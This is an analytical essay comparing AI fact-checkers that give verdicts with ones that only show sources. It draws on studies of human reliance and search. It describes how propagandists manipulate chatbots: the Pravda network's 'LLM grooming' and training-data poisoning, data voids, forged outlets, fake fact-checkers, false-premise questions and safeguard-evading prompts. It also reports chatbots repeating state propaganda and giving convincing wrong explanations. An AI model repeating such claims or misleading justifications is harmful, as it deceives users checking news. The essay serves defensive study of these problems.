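The averages look similar, but the results were very different when ChatGPT was wrong. The table shows the share of claims people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict on the claim was right, even for groups that never saw the verdict.

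| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who caught a mistake usually noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about a man's death and burial was false, then gave details that confirmed it.

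The passages contained everything a reader needed to judge the claim for only 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse when something was missing. People who read passages were also more confident than people who read only explanations, even when their answers were wrong.

### How accurate a verdict has to be

Suppose an AI's verdicts are right with probability *p*. By Si and colleagues' figures, people who see the verdict judge 0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) of claims correctly, and people who see the passages judge 0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*) correctly. These are equal at *p* ≈ 0.70, so a verdict helps more than the passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. The threshold is high because, compared with the passages, a right verdict raises readers' accuracy by only 8 points, while a wrong one lowers it by 19.

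By rough estimates, today's chatbots are slightly above that threshold on propaganda that fact-checkers have already debunked, while Grok's bot on X was slightly below it on ordinary posts in 2025.

The 70% figure is imprecise because, with 16 people in each group, the 8-point gain has a standard error of about 5 points. The break-even point would be 86% if the true gain were 3 points and 59% if it were 13 points. The researchers also used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and claims about settled facts that anyone could look up in Wikipedia. Few people asking about a recent event, such as last night's air raid, have evidence that good.

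The claims ChatGPT got wrong were also harder. Even people who saw only the claims got 49% of these right, compared with 61% of the rest, so part of the drop among people who read passages was due to the claims' difficulty. A better model would make fewer mistakes, probably on even harder claims, so the four percentages in the formula would change as *p* rose.

Two later experiments allow a similar calculation. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared ten groups of about 72 people who checked sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users. The main results cover 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had little confidence in its verdict. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so it could often have misled people.

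Without help, people judged 67.3% of these sentences correctly. A list of search results barely changed that (68.7%), but accuracy rose to 73.3% when the AI also picked out relevant quotes from the pages. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict lowered it to 69.8%. Of the nine kinds of help, only the quotes without reasoning or a verdict were significantly better than no help. They improved accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict judged 86% of sentences correctly when the AI was right, but their overall score implies that they judged only about 45% correctly when it was wrong.

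*To Believe or Not To Believe* reports the third experiment, in which 162 people checked answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an explanation from a second AI that took a position on the answer.

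The groups were similarly accurate, at 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. People took 46 seconds per answer with the full article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the explanation. The groups differed widely in how often they accepted answers. Combined with the accuracy figures, these acceptance rates imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. People who saw only the paragraphs were somewhat too suspicious and rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with about 2% for people who saw the explanation.

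| Experiment | AI right: verdict | AI right: evidence | AI wrong: verdict | AI wrong: evidence | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 79% | 35% | 54% | 70% |
| Jain and colleagues | 86% | 79% | 45% | 64% | 74% |
| *To Believe or Not To Believe* | 98% | 84% | 40% | 81% | 74% |

The middle four columns show how often people were right, and some figures in the last two rows are derived from published averages. The three break-even points are surprisingly close, given how different the tasks were, but they probably don't carry over exactly to news. In the wildlife experiment, the researchers told the second AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so it was more misleading than an honest assistant would be, which raises the break-even point. But all three experiments supplied mostly relevant evidence, and in two of them it came from sources that contained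 the answer. Worse evidence would make people who rely on it less accurate, and so lower the break-even point.

The break-even point also depends on the reader. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with people who had practised, accuracy without help on the same sentences rose to 74.1%. The quotes no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. An experienced fact-checker may gain little from either design, although someone who checks one claim a month is more like the beginners.

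### Arguments for both sides

An assistant could instead give the best case for each side and let the reader decide. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this protected people from ChatGPT's mistakes about as well as the passages did, but it helped less on claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right. People's accuracy over all the claims works out to about 69%, lower than with either the passages or the verdict.

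One reason is that an AI told to defend a false claim may invent support for it. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument against the claim gave the correct rank, but its argument for it repeated that he was third. A reader who knew nothing about baseball had to guess which was right.

People mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger. ChatGPT was supposed to argue for opposite conclusions, but it sometimes gave the same answer twice, which gave them a clue. More capable models would probably argue better for the wrong side, and readers would lose that clue.

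Jain and colleagues also showed one group two AI reports that reached opposite conclusions. This group got 64.9% of the sentences right, slightly fewer than people without help, though the difference could be due to chance. The two reports together were twice as long as any other version, and the researchers suspect that many people stopped paying attention. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version might work.

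Results on Covid-19 claims were more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with sceptical views about Covid-19 went from 62.0% to 69.0% correct after an AI debate, and from 59.3% to 64.3% after hearing from a single AI adviser. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. When the single adviser argued against people with mainstream views, their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate helps people.

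Debate seems most useful when the alternative is a persuasive adviser who may be wrong. It is less useful when the evidence strongly favors one side. To make the best case that a Patriot missile hit the Kyiv monastery, an assistant would have to make a denial from Moscow sound comparable to drone wreckage, which would be false balance even if every sentence were accurate.

### Whether people open the sources

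Evidence helps only people who read it. In a study by Warren and colleagues, participants could click to open two documents beside each claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no explanation of the AI's verdict and a little over half among those who saw one.

In a small pilot, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and set no time limit. Participants were even more interested in the documents, and often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked instead whether people would use the AI's prediction or do more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim.

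In the main experiment, people accepted 73% of the AI's correct predictions and 36% of its wrong ones. The second rate is high enough to do harm, but it is lower than the rate for AI explanations in the wildlife experiment. The comparison is loose because declining a prediction meant asking for more research, which is easier than deciding that the claim is false. Every group also saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment shows that people will read evidence alongside a verdict, but not how well they would judge from the evidence alone.

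Far fewer people open sources when they have to follow a link to another website. Besides the 22% to 28% click rate from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Warren and colleagues cite an experiment with a rate of about 10% overall and about 7% for health questions. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), users of several chatbots hovered over or clicked a reference less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were generally satisfied with the answers, even from chatbots with less accurate references.

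The 64% figure is probably close to the most a designer could hope for, because Warren and colleagues paid people to assess claims and gave them two short documents. Someone checking a headline on a phone may have ten links and little time. Still, the contrast suggests that a provenance-only answer should quote the important passage instead of only linking to it. Jain and colleagues also found that selected quotes helped but a list of search results didn't.

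Warren and colleagues note that answers with sources reduced overreliance in the 2025 experiment, even though most people didn't click the links. The researchers had chosen only accurate, high-quality sources, so seeing a reputable name may have been enough. A reputable name would have been a poor guide to the Le Point video, because the name was forged.

Opening a link isn't enough either. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examines reports by 14 AI models that search the web and cite what they find. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, and the leading models' links mostly went to relevant pages. But the pages supported between 24% and 77% of the cited facts, depending on the model. To catch most of these errors, a reader has to find the relevant sentence, not just confirm that the page is real and on the right subject.

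People also need to know who wrote the evidence. Warren and colleagues hid the sources' names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained about this, and some tried to judge a document's reliability by its format, language and especially its use of statistics. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents showed whether the sources were respectable. Propagandists can easily supply numbers, as they did in the false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France.

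*Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, by Aslett, Godel and colleagues, found that people judged news better when they knew the source or could read the full text. Participants judged popular articles within 48 hours of publication, seeing either the headline and opening or the full text, with or without the source. Knowing the source helped most when people visited the website itself, perhaps because they could learn something about the publisher from the site's design and advertisements.

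### A fact-check without its rating

Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fake News and True News Assessment*, tested how people judge news claims when they see evidence without a verdict. They ran three online experiments with Americans. Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?* reports a total of more than 1,000 participants and 22 news claims, some true and some false. Some people judged the claims without help. Others read a summary of the evidence from PolitiFact, with the final rating removed, or raw results from a search for the claim.

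The PolitiFact summaries raised accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points. The gain held for political claims too, whether or not the evidence supported what people already believed. If half the claims are true, a 6 to 7 point gain in accuracy equals 12 to 14 points in discernment, compared with the 18 points of discernment that human fact-checks added in the 2023 headline experiment. Removing the verdict may therefore have reduced the benefit only a little, although the experiments used different claims and different people.

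The result supports provenance-only answers less than it seems to, because a PolitiFact writer had already investigated the claim, reached a conclusion and chosen the evidence that justified it. The summary left out the verdict "false", but its evidence still supported that verdict. An AI that has to choose evidence without first knowing the answer has a harder job. If it works out the answer first, readers depend on its judgement as much as they would if it gave a verdict, but they can't see that judgement.

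Raw search results worked less well. In their third experiment, Baiyere and colleagues sorted pieces of evidence into three groups: helpful, merely on the same subject, and irrelevant. Helpful evidence improved people's judgement, but weaker evidence could make them more inclined to believe claims in general, so that they judged true claims better and false ones worse. It could also have the opposite effect. According to Smith School of Business, irrelevant or merely related material could make people worse at recognising true claims.

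For example, someone asking whether a strike hit the school in Minab might get accurate background on Iranian censorship and on fake videos from earlier wars. None of it shows whether the school was hit, but it could easily make them doubt a strike that happened.

People made better use of raw search results if they had first unscrambled words connected with truth and lying, an exercise meant to make them think critically. The search results then helped almost as much as the PolitiFact summaries. Before showing its sources, an assistant could ask a short question, such as what evidence would change the reader's mind. Nobody knows whether the effect would last after someone had seen the question dozens of times.

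### Searching for the answer

Many media literacy guides tell people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments with Americans between 2019 and 2021 (*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, 2023). They picked the most popular recent articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, and panels of professional fact-checkers rated each one. Participants rated the same articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine.

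In two of the experiments, the researchers encouraged or required one group to search and compared it with a group given no such instruction. In the other three, each person rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. The table shows by how many percentage points searching changed the share of people who called an article true. The last column subtracts the change for false articles from the change for true ones.

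| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Before and after, new articles | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. Before and after, same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. Before and after, Covid-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, recorded Google searches | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

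Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed to false.

Belief in true articles usually rose as well, though the increases in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. Discernment improved slightly in two experiments and fell in three. Searching seems to have made people more likely to believe articles in general, without making them much better or worse at telling true from false. Belief in true articles rose most when they came from low-quality sites, probably because people found the same story elsewhere. Most people already believed the true articles from mainstream sites, so belief in those had less room to rise.

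The data void probably explains why belief in false articles increased. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results people saw. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site that NewsGuard rated as unreliable, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. It neither rose nor fell among people who saw only highly rated sites. People chose their own search terms, so other differences between them may explain part of this pattern.

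The search results depended heavily on the words people used. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. This was partly because Google found the original article again, but the gap was still large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded that article. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search using the headline or address.

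One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered". Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so people who typed it mostly found the sites that had spread it. Some publishers choose such phrases on purpose, but a data void can also arise because no reliable outlet has covered the story. The third experiment shows that waiting doesn't always help, because many false stories never get a fact-check.

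These results have some weaknesses. The fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false articles whose rating didn't depend on a single vote, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Google's results have also changed since 2021. People who decide for themselves to look something up may search more carefully than people told to, but an exploratory analysis of people who searched without encouragement found a similar effect.

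Searching can also make people more sceptical of misleading content. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical before they searched, and there was plenty of reliable information about Covid-19 to find. The result doesn't show whether searching would also have made them doubt accurate videos.

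A provenance-only analyst does the searching for the user, so it could avoid some of these mistakes. It can try several wordings, look for the original source and leave out sites that only copy one another. But if it searches for the user's exact words and lists whatever comes back, it will run into the same data voids, and a tidy list of five sites may look more convincing than a page of search results.

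In the first days of the Le Point story, readers would have learned more from a statement that the magazine had published no such investigation than from a list of sites. To make that statement, an assistant has to look for evidence that should exist if the story is true, and report that it is missing.

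## How can each design be manipulated?

Both designs depend on what an AI analyst finds on the web, so anyone who can change what it finds can corrupt a verdict or a list of sources. A propagandist can publish many copies of a claim, write about a subject that no reliable outlet has covered, or impersonate an outlet that people trust. A user who believes a false claim can also skew the result by asking about it as if it were true.

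| Route | Effect on a verdict | Effect on a source list |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies of a claim | The analyst takes repetition for support | One claim appears as several sources that seem to agree |
| A data void | The analyst finds only the false version and repeats it | Every link leads to the false version |
| An impersonated outlet | The analyst believes the claim because it trusts the outlet | The list names the outlet as the source |
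| A false-premise question | The analyst explains an event that never happened | The search returns pages that share the false premise |

Propagandists often combine these. The Le Point story, for example, combined a forged logo with many copies and an early data void.

### The Pravda network

The best-known source of copied claims is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea called TigerWeb runs the sites, which published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. Several research groups therefore suspect that the sites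 are aimed at AI models. They call this *LLM grooming*, which means publishing claims in the hope that large language models will absorb and repeat them.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Each chatbot got each claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request meant to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, debunked them in about half and declined to judge in the rest.

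A month later, researchers in Manchester and Bern got a much lower figure. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and three were about widely debunked claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were mostly about details that appeared only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in each city.

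| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

Alyukov and colleagues found links to Pravda at a fairly similar rate to NewsGuard. The two teams differ far more on how often chatbots endorsed the false claims, and their questions probably explain much of that difference. Two of NewsGuard's three question styles pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions and requested a plain yes or no. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots and published a single rate across all chatbots and styles. Its 33.6% is therefore too high an estimate for someone who asks a major chatbot a neutral question, and the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues is too low for someone who already believes the story.

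Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The first criticism is fair, but the second seems weaker because NewsGuard scored debunks separately, although it did count an answer that repeated a claim with only a caveat as misinformation.

Neither figure measures how many errors the network caused. At least 95 of the 151 false answers in NewsGuard's test contained no link to Pravda, and the network mostly copies claims available elsewhere. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells AI companies a product that tracks such claims and sites.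 But the observation is plausible, since blocking Pravda doesn't remove the claims from the sites it copies.

### Is anyone deliberately feeding the chatbots?

The strongest evidence of intent is a January 2025 talk to Russian officials by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told them that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk shows that at least one propagandist wants to influence AI, but NewsGuard names a different man as the owner of TigerWeb, and the network's tiny readership has other possible explanations. For example, a contractor might publish millions of articles because the number looks impressive in a report to whoever is paying. Alyukov and colleagues point out that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

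Alyukov and colleagues base their argument against grooming on which questions produced Pravda links. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, the links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims contained one. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, 20 were about details that matched Pravda stories and 14 were replies to NewsGuard's questions, which were also quite obscure. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they run into a data void.

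The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence against deliberate feeding of chatbots. Even if TigerWeb were trying its hardest to reach them, good reporting on NATO's role in Ukraine would crowd out Pravda's articles, and the campaign would succeed first where it had the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda doesn't seem to be aiming at gaps, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They say they can't rule the possibility out.

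The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, also blames data voids in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and Riddle, a site about Russian affairs, argues that the findings don't contradict each other. Anyone who publishes 3.6 million articles a year will fill some voids without intending to. The motive matters for sanctions and diplomacy, but a user who gets a false answer about laboratories in Armenia is misled either way.

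In the experiment, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers with Pravda links, yet Copilot, ChatGPT and Grok together supported false claims just seven times. A company that improves its chatbot's verdicts may therefore still have a problem with its sources, or the reverse.

False claims can reach chatbots through training data as well as through search, and blocking a website no longer helps once its claims are in the training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, considers it almost certain that the network's owners want to influence language models.

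A page in Common Crawl's archive may still never reach a model, because developers filter what they use. DFRLab gave a large Meta model the opening of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the experiment can't show whether models memorize those articles. Even a model that can recite an article may reject its claims when asked about them.

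In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), other researchers deliberately trained models on documents that gave the wrong capital for a country, then had them pick capitals in a card game that the training had never mentioned. A model's answer about the capital did not predict which card it would choose. If this carries over to news, a model could reject a false claim when asked directly but still rely on it when choosing sources, and a test of its verdicts would miss that. At least one developer has tried to keep such material out of its training data; *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions before training.

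### Subjects that nobody reliable has covered

After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that the attack had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. Denmark's military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Sadeghi writes that before the claim, the name had mainly been associated with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American, so a search for it found little besides the false story. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story as fact.

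A provenance-only analyst would have had the same pages. It could have listed several sites that reported Hansen's death, all copying Russian state media, and none that denied it. The best answer in the first hours was probably that only Russian state media and sites repeating them had reported the death, and that Denmark had not confirmed it. An analyst can say that without giving a verdict, but only if it looks for a Danish statement.

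A single published correction seems to make a large difference to whether models reject a false claim. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications by state-sponsored operations. The models rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Overall, they repeated the false claim in 3% of answers and left the user unable to tell whether it was true in another 16%.

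Together, these rates imply that only about three in ten of the fabrications had a certified fact-check. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which newspapers also cover, so newspaper coverage probably explains some of the 17-point difference. But the models often repeated the particular vocabulary of published corrections, which suggests that they had learned from those corrections. NPR reports a similar finding by Morgan Wack and other researchers.

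Giving chatbots access to the web improves their answers on subjects that reliable outlets have covered and can make them worse on other subjects. The Decoder describes NewsGuard's tests of ten chatbots before and after most of them gained live search. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35%. By subtraction, correct answers rose from 51% to 65%, a slightly smaller increase than for false answers. NewsGuard chose the false claims used in the tests, so the balance of correct and false answers may be better on ordinary questions.

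Voids are also more common in small languages. Sadeghi cites tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. Someone who asks in Finnish would be safer with an analyst that also searches in English, as long as it says which language the evidence came from.

### Borrowed names

Impersonation is more dangerous to a design that only shows sources than to one that gives a verdict, because the first offers readers little besides the sources' names. An analyst who traced the Le Point story only as far as the logo, without checking the magazine's own website, would name a respected magazine as the source, as Meta AI did.

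The pro-Russian operation Storm-1516 has made such forgeries routine. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) describes how a network of websites spreads its stories in France, sometimes posing as Le Monde, Le Parisien or the public broadcasters. These imitations are relatively easy to expose because the analyst can check the real outlets' archives. Storm-1516 also invents outlets, such as a "Boston Times". With no real publication for comparison, the analyst has to check whether the outlet has named staff, an address and a history, which takes more work and gives a less certain answer.

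Propagandists can use a fake institution in the same way as a fake newspaper. The US and the EU have sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation but was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study in which the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine used the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

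The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they endorsed the foundation's material, repeated it uncritically or presented it as a legitimate part of the debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. This last failure would matter most under a provenance-only design, because a reader who sees "a human rights foundation reports" gets an accurate-looking origin for the claim but no information that would lead them to distrust it.

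These results may not hold for the apps that most people use. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model that was available only to developers. Mistral replied that the raw model in the study lacks the built-in reasoning of its finished product.

Sometimes a claim acquires a respectable source without any forgery. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network among Wikipedia's references. An analyst that traces a claim only as far as Wikipedia would show the reader Wikipedia's name but not the Pravda article cited there.

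### Imitation fact-checkers

States imitate fact-checkers as well as news outlets. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a site called War on Fakes began publishing "fact-checks" that supported the official Russian line. One compared a video of a wounded child in Mariupol to supposedly staged footage from Syria. DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal* (2022) explains that by posing as an apolitical fact-checker, an outlet gains some of the moral authority people give to real ones. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* calls the tactic "mimicry and legitimation" and notes that Russian outlets also copy the methods of open-source investigators.

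The Global Fact-Checking Network extends the idea to a whole association. Its name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), the established body that certifies fact-checkers, and Euronews (2025) considers this unlikely to be a coincidence. EDMO's *Putin’s new plan to undermine fact-checking* reports that the network's promoters announced it in November 2024. DW identifies the founders as Russia's state news agency TASS and ANO Dialog, a nonprofit with close ties to the Kremlin.

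Rosauro, who investigated the network for the fact-checking agency Lupa, reports that one of its members, a "fact-checking agency" called Lapsha Media, is a project of ANO Dialog. Another member has claimed that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was a fraud. The network has also published an article "debunking" a report by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that ChatGPT advances Russia's interests. The article praised TASS and did not mention that NRK had relied on NewsGuard's investigation.

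An analyst that counted fact-checks without checking who wrote them would find NRK's report disputed and might call the question unresolved. A source list would give a similar impression by showing the report next to the fact-check that disputes it. If the list also cited TASS and Lapsha Media, the reader would see three organisations agreeing and might not learn how closely they are connected.

Checking for IFCN certification would catch this imitation, but as a general rule it would leave large gaps. ASL19 notes that Factnameh is the only certified organisation that works in Persian, so an analyst that accepted only certified fact-checkers would have one for the whole of Iran, and none for any claim Factnameh had not examined.

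An imitation fact-check can also be accurate. The regime-linked Iranian fact-checkers who called the protests staged were right that someone had altered the photographs with AI. But that doesn't show the protests were staged, because people can edit a picture of a real crowd. If a user uploads such a photograph and asks whether it is fake, "yes" is a correct verdict that the regime can quote. The regime can also quote a provenance-only answer such as "fact-checkers found signs of AI editing." Under either design, the assistant should also describe the other evidence that the protest took place.

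### What a signed file proves

Some camera makers, software companies and news organisations hope to settle questions about images with Content Credentials, a signed record attached to a file. The record can include which camera or program made the file, when, and how it was edited afterwards. The software computes a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash and the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the signer's public certificate to check that the signature is valid and that nothing has changed since.

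A valid signature proves that whoever held the key vouched for this record of this file. If Le Point signed its videos, an analyst could quickly confirm that a genuine one came from the magazine. A signed photograph of the school in Minab, with the date and location, would have been good evidence against the posts claiming the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan.

But the signature doesn't cover what people say about the picture. A signed photograph of the burning cathedral in Kyiv could show which camera took it and when, but someone could still post it with the caption "Patriot missile hits monastery". The signature also doesn't guarantee that the scene was real, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen showing a fake. Even a synthetic image can have a valid credential, though the record may identify it as AI-made.

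A missing signature proves very little. Most cameras and phones still don't sign their files, and screenshots and many uploads remove signatures. A protester may also delete a signature to avoid being identified. Suppose 5% of genuine photographs online were signed and no forged ones were. If a photograph seemed equally likely to be genuine or forged, a missing signature would lower the probability that it was genuine only from 50% to 48.7%. An analyst that called unsigned photographs "unverified" might be technically right, but it would give governments an easy way to dismiss almost any photograph of a protest.

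Credentials are valuable in a provenance-only design where they exist, as long as the assistant states what they cover. For example, "Signed by the camera on 15 June, caption not checked" is accurate, whereas a green tick beside the whole post would suggest that everything in it, including the caption, had been checked.

### Questions that assume the answer

A propagandist doesn't need to tamper with an assistant that judges claims if users repeat the false claim in their questions. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six accepted the premise and gave reasons, some citing Pravda articles. Ukraine had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available there.

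The wording of a question also changes which sources an assistant cites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank. Researchers asked 15 questions in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Russian state sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions with a built-in opinion, such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a fixed view. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

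Some of this happens because chatbots return what users ask for. A person who asks for evidence that NATO is prolonging the war will get more Russian sources than one who asks about obstacles to peace, because Russian outlets make that argument. This becomes a problem when the answer doesn't identify those sources as Russian. When asked for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT cited verified sources alongside an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. Readers could not have known from the website's name that the article came from Russian state media.

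An analyst that gives verdicts has an advantage when a question contains a false premise, because it can reject the premise in the first sentence of its answer, as all six chatbots did with NPR's question about the monastery. A provenance-only analyst can't say that the premise is false, but it can put the contrary evidence first, for example that Truth Social was never available in Ukraine. To find that evidence, it has to search for whether a ban happened as well as why.

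### How the failures look to a reader

When manipulation corrupts an assistant's verdict, the result is a single false statement. Readers may well believe it, but anyone who knows better can point to it, and testers can count such errors. Propagandists can also quote it easily. Sadeghi reports that Russian and Chinese state media have cited chatbots' answers to support otherwise unsubstantiated stories. A headline saying that an American AI confirmed a story serves this purpose better than one saying that it listed the article.

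A corrupted source list can mislead readers without containing a false statement. Each site did publish the claim, and each link works, but the list gives the false impression that the sites reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that one honest report would triple the odds in its favour. Five independent reports would raise the probability from 50% to 99.6%. Five copies of one report should raise it only to 75%, and to less than that if the original came from a propagandist. The reader often can't tell from the list alone whether the reports are independent or copied.

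An assistant can judge a claim correctly and still cite unreliable sources. In NewsGuard's test, one chatbot rightly said there was no definitive evidence that Trump had ordered the closure of a US base in Greece, but its sources included three Pravda articles promoting the story. Alyukov and colleagues examined 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting the false claim. About two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation, but the other third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one of the 30 explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

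A list of sources gives a careful reader something to investigate. Five links to sites with similar names and identical paragraphs are suspicious, but a reader who sees only the verdict "true" wouldn't know that it was based on those sites. Since most people don't open the links, the analyst would have to check them and tell readers that "these five articles all repeat one Telegram post". This doesn't settle whether the claim is true, but it requires the analyst to judge which sources are independent, and a propagandist who can fool it about that can corrupt the list.

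## Can either design be politically neutral?

No design can be neutral in every sense. An AI analyst might be neutral by taking no position, by applying the same standard of evidence to every side, or by giving answers that every side accepts. In the case of the Kyiv monastery, taking no position means reporting what Moscow and Kyiv each said. Applying the same standard means asking both governments for physical evidence, then saying that a Russian drone hit the cathedral, because the wreckage supports Kyiv's account. Both governments would accept little more than the statement that the cathedral burned.

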